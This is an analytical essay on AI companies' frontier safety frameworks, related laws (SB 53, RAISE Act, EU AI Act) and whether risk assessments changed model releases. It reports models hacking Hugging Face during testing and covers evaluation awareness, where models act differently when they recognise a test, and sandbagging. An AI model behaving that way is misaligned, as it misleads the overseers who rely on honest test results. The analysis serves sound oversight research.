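Judging a model by how much risk it adds beyond competitors' models is sound reasoning for one company, but it can lead to a bad result for everyone. Suppose three companies have models that could help someone carry out a catastrophic attack. The first release creates a 5% chance of disaster, the second adds 1 percentage point and the third adds half a point. If every company accepts up to 2 points of added risk, none of them will release first. But if one company misjudges its model or doesn't care about the risk, the other two can follow without breaking their own rules,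 and the total risk rises from 5% to 6.5%.

OpenAI's clause limits this problem more than Anthropic's does, because it requires a public announcement and evidence about an actual model. Anthropic requires its board and trust to approve a decision based largely on this argument, while OpenAI's clause has no such requirement. A company could adopt both protections.

### Microsoft's and Meta's product reviews

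Frontier safety frameworks cover only catastrophic risks. A model that passes every test under these frameworks may still go into a hiring tool that treats women unfairly. Companies handle that kind of harm through ordinary product review.

The 2022 version of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard requires teams to complete an impact assessment early in a system's development, usually while they are still defining what the product should do. Teams describe the system's intended uses, the people it could affect, and how it might fail or be misused. Reviewers must approve the assessment before development starts, and the team must update it at least once a year and before each new stage of release. The initial assessment is better timed than the Canadian government's gender analysis usually was.

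Microsoft's teams must also report "sensitive uses" to a central Office of Responsible AI, meaning uses that could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. The office can impose binding requirements on the team. Microsoft reported that teams made more than 900 submissions between 2019 and 2023, but the total doesn't show how many products changed as a result. The procedure also relies on teams to recognise sensitive uses, and deadlines give them a reason not to.

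NPR reported in May 2025, from internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of privacy and other risks to users. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases get an "instant decision" listing the risks and what the team must do about them. Before launch, the team would confirm that it had met those requirements. Human reviewers had previously examined changes by default, but under the plan a team would usually have to request a human review.

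Meta said this would speed up decisions and free its experts to work on new and complicated problems. It said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would audit the results. But the documents also showed Meta considering automation in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. In October 2025 it cut jobs in its risk organisation, saying that automated review had become more consistent.

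Reserving experts for difficult cases is a good idea, and an automated reviewer may well apply the rules more evenly than tired staff do. Its weak point is that it relies on the product team's answers to a questionnaire. If the team does not realise that teenagers will use a feature, or would rather not mention it, the software will underestimate the product's risks. Human reviewers who know the product can ask about what the team left out. Meta's audits would catch such omissions only if the auditors look at the product as well as the answers.

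### What the law adds

Until 2026, a company that broke its own framework faced mainly embarrassment. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect that January, requires developers of the most powerful models with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must cover how they assess catastrophic risk, which thresholds they use, and how they decide whether safeguards are adequate. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessment with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

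New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed this limit and made the law very similar to California's.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories write a framework with their own criteria for acceptable risk, and promise not to go ahead with a model that fails them. They give the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each model around the time of release. They publish only a summary of it, and only where that helps reduce the risk.

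Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...", August 2026).

| | California | New York (from 2027) | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company assess the risk? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
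| Must it publish the result? | A summary | A summary | The AI Office gets a full report; the public may get a summary |
| Must it follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signed the code |
| Does the law set a level of safety? | No | No | No fixed level, but the Commission can demand more safeguards or restrict a model |

A California company does not violate SB 53 by releasing a model with a 5% chance of causing a disaster if its framework allows that risk and the company says so honestly. In Europe, the Commission could decide that the company had not reduced the risk enough, even if its framework allowed it. To do so, the Commission would need its own evidence about the model and the staff to produce it.

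GovAI notes that companies' frameworks were a foundation for all three laws. This is an unusually direct case of the process Edelman described in employment law, because California enforces rules that each company writes for itself.

### Why a vague promise is safer

A law that enforces only what a company has promised gives the company a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises to delay a model until expert testers need at least 100 hours to bypass its safeguards, and another promises "robust" safeguards. Both launch models whose safeguards testers bypass in 90 hours. An attorney general would have to argue about what "robust" means to show that the second developer broke its promise, but can prove that the first did, even though the first may have been more careful throughout.

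In 2024, Anthropic checked its compliance with its own policy and found that it had completed one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It could find this lapse only because the deadline was exact. The next version of the policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said one lesson was that it needed more flexibility because frequent deadlines had led to rushed tests, which is a good reason. The new version also replaced prespecified tests with a more general duty to show that a model was well below each threshold.

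These changes came before SB 53, so the law cannot have caused them. Companies have a good reason to avoid exact rules, because the science moves fast and a test that was hard in 2024 may be trivial now. Legal liability probably also makes them prefer flexible rules, but nobody can yet say by how much. A $1 million fine is small compared with the cost of delaying a major model, so companies may worry more about plaintiffs quoting a precise promise in a private lawsuit.

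Companies have also begun to separate their legal promises from their voluntary ones. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for the California and EU rules alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 alongside its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. With separate documents, a company can keep ambitious goals without risking a fine each time it misses one, which may be better than dropping the goals. But readers can easily assume that the state will enforce the voluntary document when it may enforce only the legal one.

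SB 53 limits the problem by requiring a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and by prohibiting materially misleading statements about how the company manages catastrophic risk. Neither rule requires the original promise to be clear. Legislators could require each framework to state which test results would stop a release, while leaving that choice to the company.

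A regulator could check whether a framework is clear enough by giving ten independent experts the framework and test results for an invented model, then asking them whether the company may release that model. If nine agree, the framework contains a rule that a court could apply. An even split means the framework leaves the decision to whoever the company has put in charge.

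## Have AI companies' assessments changed what they release?

AI companies' frameworks leave most release decisions to executives, so we have to look at what executives did with the test results. In 2025 and 2026, the results quite often changed how a company released a model, such as which safeguards the company added or who could use the model. There is much less evidence that the results stopped a release altogether. Some changes also suited the company's business. A company short of computing power, for instance, may be happy to offer an expensive new model to only a few customers.

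| Decision | What the company knew | Did its own rules call for this? | Would business reasons explain it equally well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic adds weapons filters to Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | It could not rule out dangerous abilities | Yes | No, filters cost money and block some harmless requests |
| OpenAI delays an open model (July 2025) | It wanted more tests | Not clearly | Yes, a strong rival had just appeared |
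| OpenAI adds cybersecurity safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | It could not rule out dangerous abilities | Yes | Mostly no |
| Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | The model could find and exploit unknown software flaws | No | Partly |
| Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology filters (August 2026) | The filters blocked too much harmless work | Not clearly | Yes |

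### Safeguards for dangers nobody could rule out

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the new filters although it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. It could no longer show that the model was safe without them, as it had for earlier models, and under its policy that was sufficient reason to use them. OpenAI reasoned the same way about biology when it launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and about hacking when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, although the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* acknowledges that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Fortune (2026) reported that the safeguards included automated monitoring and limiting advanced capabilities to trusted users.

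The assessments mattered in these cases, because a company interested only in sales would probably not have added the safeguards when it did. But the safeguards also allowed the companies to launch. We don't know whether either company would have waited if its safeguards had not been ready, which would have been a harder test of its rules.

Companies can also loosen safeguards after a launch. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic made the model block about 85% fewer biology requests, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic wanted to reduce false alarms. If the filter had been blocking 1,000 requests a day and only ten were dangerous, Anthropic could have let 850 harmless ones through without reducing safety. But if the 850 had included five dangerous ones, the filter would have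 caught only half as many dangerous requests as before, and the overall reduction would still have been 85%. To judge the change, outsiders would need to know what share of dangerous requests the filter caught before and after it.

### The model that Anthropic kept back

Anthropic's decision on Claude Mythos Preview was the most restrictive of the five. In testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for the model but did not release it to the public. It let organisations that maintain important software use the model, but only for cybersecurity work.

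No rule required Anthropic to restrict the release. The company wrote in a footnote that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and hacking is not one of the four dangers that the policy covers. So an informal judgement restricted a release far more than the company's formal thresholds had. This reflects well on the people who made the judgement, but it gives outsiders little basis for predicting what the company will do next time.

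A shortage of computing power could explain part of the decision. But if that had been the main reason, Anthropic could have raised the price or limited each customer's usage, without choosing partners by the software they maintain or restricting what they did with the model. The terms fit the safety explanation better, though describing a model as too dangerous to sell is also very good publicity.

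Withholding the model may have prevented less harm than the test results suggest. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026) reports that a company in Prague used a much smaller and cheaper model to reproduce the few cybersecurity results that outsiders could verify. The company used a better "harness", the software that gives a model tools and directs its work, and skilled attackers could presumably do the same. The essay adds that Fable, the publicly released successor, needs much less expertise from its user, so withholding such a model may slow unskilled attackers more than skilled ones.

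The restriction lasted about nine weeks. On 9 June, Anthropic released the next model as Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for vetted users, citing the model's powerful capabilities as the reason for the split (Anthropic, 2026). Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a third-party archive of the system card, reports that Anthropic suspended access to both three days later, following a US government export-control directive. Anthropic later restored access to Fable 5. The suspension was more drastic than anything Anthropic's own assessment of the model had led to.

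Anthropic had also used testing to control access inside the company. Before letting its staff use an early version of Mythos Preview widely, it held its first review of whether a model might damage internal systems, which lasted 24 hours. Wider access did depend on the review, but a day is a short time to examine a model that the company already suspected was unusually capable.

### A delay and some late reports

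OpenAI's open model is a less clear case. In June 2025 the company postponed it, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned an unexpected research result. In July he postponed it again, saying OpenAI needed time for more safety tests. Caution made sense because a company cannot withdraw a model that people have downloaded. OpenAI trained a version that it tried to make as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It concluded that even this version fell short of "High" capability, and released the model on 5 August.

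However, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2, a strong open model, in the same week as the second delay, so OpenAI may have wanted time to improve its own model. OpenAI clearly used the delay for testing, but that does not prove that testing was the reason for the delay.

Other companies released models before publishing their assessments. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the first model card for it about three weeks later. Google called the March release experimental and said it had already tested the model. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a safety pledge it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card about six weeks later. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model.

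When a company publishes its report after releasing a model, outsiders can't object before people start relying on the model, and the company can write its account of the decision after seeing how the launch went. The testing may still have been done on time, and a company could make a careful decision without publishing anything. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred the largest developers from publishing their summaries late.

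### Accusations of broken promises

Within days of the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, which requires companies to follow their own frameworks (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards to prevent models with high cybersecurity risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before the launch.

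OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". In its view, a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and it believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. Yet in the system card, OpenAI advertises that the model can take on "long-running tasks". These tasks could still be much shorter than the periods the framework refers to, but readers can't check this unless the framework defines how long those periods are.

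The alleged violation is unproven, and only California's attorney general can sue under the law. But OpenAI's answer is weaker because it published its clarification of the rule in the system card released with the model, when a strict reading would have stopped the launch. OpenAI may have held this interpretation all along, but outsiders cannot check.

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its filters against bioweapons questions had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic downgraded the verdict from its previous risk report, in February. The contractors were probably not trying to build weapons, so the gap may have done no harm, and Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing it. But the company had relied on these filters when it judged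 the risk acceptable, and for most of a year it was wrong about where they were running.

Models can also cause harm during testing, before anyone decides whether to release them, and a rule that applies only at launch does not prevent this. In July 2026 OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The next month OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against in 2025. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the change might also create an obstacle for competitors. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

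### The biology decision on Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biology threshold, which concerns new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Until that summer, a model crossed this threshold if it gave "significant help" to capable groups, such as moderately funded teams with expert support. In April, Anthropic acknowledged that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already did this by making such teams more productive. It said that this was not the danger it had in mind and that it would probably revise the policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold. The September system card for Mythos 5.1 used the test of whether a model could functionally replace rare expert talent.

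The new wording is better because any useful research tool would cross the old threshold, whether or not it was dangerous. But Anthropic changed the rule after noticing that its models had arguably crossed that threshold, and no outside body had to agree that the new rule was equally protective.

For Mythos 5.2, the evidence included a trial in which participants used the model on difficult scientific scenarios. One concerned bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and the other concerned rare earths. Mowshowitz quotes the main results from the system card:

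| Measure | Result with Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|
| Participants who said the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model | 13 of 16 (bacteriophages), 14 of 16 (rare earths) |
| Graders' estimate of the time needed to reproduce the work without it | 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Highest feasibility score for any report so far | 3 out of 10 |

These results are mixed. The estimated time rose by nearly 80% compared with a model Anthropic had released only seven weeks earlier, which would be alarming if the threshold were about saving experts' time. But the plans were still poor. The model cited research that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. Someone who needs an expert to spot such mistakes has not replaced the expert, so I think Anthropic's decision was reasonable under the revised wording.

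The opposite decision might not have changed much. In September, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biology safeguards it had used on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, although it had judged that none of them crossed the threshold. The decision may matter more for Mythos, which has looser biology safeguards than Fable. Organisations doing biomedical research can apply for access, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says Anthropic had recently expanded the programme that vets them. Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason to prefer the conclusion it reached, though the low feasibility scores also support it.

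Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but doubts that this kind of testing will catch a sudden jump in ability before it happens. Each new model does a little better than the last, the company notes the same weaknesses, and none reaches the threshold, until someone works out how to get around the weaknesses. He thinks it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 made this possible, but he is not convinced that the tests would have shown it if it had.

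This doubt is reasonable because the trial measured only what a few people could do in a short time with the tools they had. Teams reported significant problems with those tools that were not necessarily the model's fault, so better software could make the same model more useful after release. The Prague company's results suggest such gains can be large, at least in cybersecurity. A small trial can also miss a rare discovery. Suppose one user in 20 would find a way of working that overcomes the model's poor judgement. Even if all 16 people in a scenario worked separately, there would be a 44% chance that none found it. The model may have millions of users after launch, though the safeguards and vetting should stop most of them from trying anything dangerous.

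Anthropic could repeat the trial on models it has already released, using the best methods found since. It could also set warning levels below the threshold. The technology news site gentic.news argues that a threshold describing only the final danger biases companies towards "not crossed", because they keep that conclusion when the evidence is uncertain. If Anthropic set a warning level at a feasibility score of 4, for example, the next modest improvement would trigger a response decided in advance.

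A more numerical threshold might not end the argument. Mowshowitz reports that four days before the launch, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. This estimate is not directly comparable to Anthropic's AI research threshold, which requires a doubling, because Anthropic measures the doubling against the pace before AI contributed much.

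### What outside graders can see

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, is one of several outside groups that have graded the companies. For its AI Safety Index, staff gather evidence from public documents and a company questionnaire, and a panel of experts awards the grades. In December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while five other companies, including Meta and xAI, got grades in the D range. No company scored above a D on preparing for the risk of losing control of highly advanced AI.

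Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have reached only 52%. Nearly all the frameworks had no numerical limit on acceptable risk and did not specify which capabilities would make the company pause development.

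Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept the promises they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting models from theft was only 17%, although security is hard to see from outside, and some companies may do more than they disclose.

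OpenAI scored 83% in one exercise and at most 35% in another. The two results are compatible because the graders asked different questions, but neither group asked whether a bad test result would have stopped a launch. A company could improve most of these grades by publishing more, even if it released the same models on the same dates. The grades help find gaps in a company's framework and embarrass companies without one, but they are weak evidence about whether an assessment is box-ticking.

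Outside testers see more than graders do, but they usually don't check compliance either. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release and said it was not trying to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold.

### Two weeks to test a model

AI assessors may have to start again every few weeks with a model that is harder to assess than the last. Officials who analyse a policy's effects on women and men also complain about deadlines, but they rarely have this problem. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. METR had ten business days to test Opus 5.5. It had the same time for Mythos 5.1, when it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff (METR, 2026). METR was not paid for this work,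 and Anthropic could review and edit the published summaries, though METR approved the final text.

Testers are also running out of tests that are hard enough, so more time would not fully solve the problem. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but could not find one and said it would have to develop more hard tasks. It still thought the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic. Writing a good test can take longer than the time between two model releases, so testers increasingly have to extrapolate.

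Anthropic had the same difficulty with Mythos Preview, which did so well on many of its most objective tests that those tests could no longer measure improvement. The company turned to trends and reports from its own staff, which it called "inherently subjective". Late in the process, it also found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model.

Assessors can save time by testing only what has changed. Anthropic judged Opus 5.5 partly by comparing it with the older Mythos 5.1, and found that it had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the biology threshold. But if the assessors were wrong about the older model, they will repeat the mistake in every later comparison.

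Testers can also finish too long before a launch. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release, and concern an early version of the model (METR, 2026). Early testing gives a company more time to respond, so it is good practice as long as somebody checks that the final version has not become more capable.

The pressure to shorten testing comes largely from competition. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to assess new models, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI said it had become more efficient, partly through automation. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman overruled his safety team in 2024 and squeezed months of testing for GPT-4o into a week because of competition. If the plaintiff's account is accurate, OpenAI scheduled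 the assessment with little time to act on a bad result.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. A pension law, by contrast, has the same effects whether or not anyone is analysing it. A model that behaves well only when tested could look safer than it is, and one that deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous skills could look less capable than it is.

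The problem seems to be growing. Anthropic examined the internal workings of its models during simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. It found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test, and that this influenced a meaningful choice, in 43% of conversations with Mythos 5.2, 36% with Opus 5.5 and 32% with the earlier Opus 5. OpenAI also reported more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November 2026.

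These figures do not show how far the test results are wrong, because that also depends on how much a model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of difficult situations, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 43% of tests, testers will see it misbehave in about 5.7% of them. If it recognises 95%, they will see it misbehave in 0.5% and may conclude that it is very safe. A model that behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test would give accurate results even if it recognised every one.

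The important number is how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the Mythos 5.2 card gives little or no estimate of this. A company can measure it by suppressing the model's internal signs of awareness and seeing whether it behaves worse, as Anthropic tried with Mythos Preview. It can also compare test results with a sample of real use after release, but by then it has already decided to release the model.

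### What companies would have to disclose

A company could show that an assessment was capable of changing its decision by writing down, before testing, which results would make it delay, restrict or cancel the release. It could publish the dated document with the results, or give it to a regulator in advance if the details might help an attacker. For Mythos 5.2, we would then know whether a feasibility score of 5 would have crossed the threshold, and whether Anthropic had decided this before it saw the actual score of 3.

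The company should do the same for its overall ratings. In June 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low" in the Fable 5 system card, but the card's summary gave it as "low" until the company corrected the error about two weeks later. In August it raised the rating to "low", and in September it released Mythos 5.1 with that rating. Both levels may well be acceptable, but readers can't tell what the difference means without knowing which rating would have stopped the launch.

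It would also help if companies published the planned launch date at the start of testing, the date each major test ended, and the actual launch date. One launch on schedule means little, but if 20 in a row went ahead as planned, including several where the last results arrived the day before, it would be hard to believe that the company had left itself room to change its mind.

For each release, a company could list what it changed because of a test and what it had planned to change anyway. It could add a short entry for every model or feature it shelved. When it restricts access for safety reasons, an auditor who can see its accounts could confirm whether it had the computing power to serve more customers. Such an audit would have settled much of the doubt about Mythos Preview without revealing commercial secrets.

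Specific disclosures can also change a release directly. In the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic announced that it would secretly make the model less helpful to some users developing advanced AI models. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic dropped the secrecy within 48 hours, after a strongly negative reaction. Users could object because Anthropic had told them exactly what it planned to do, and they would have had nothing to object to if the card had only mentioned "appropriate safeguards".
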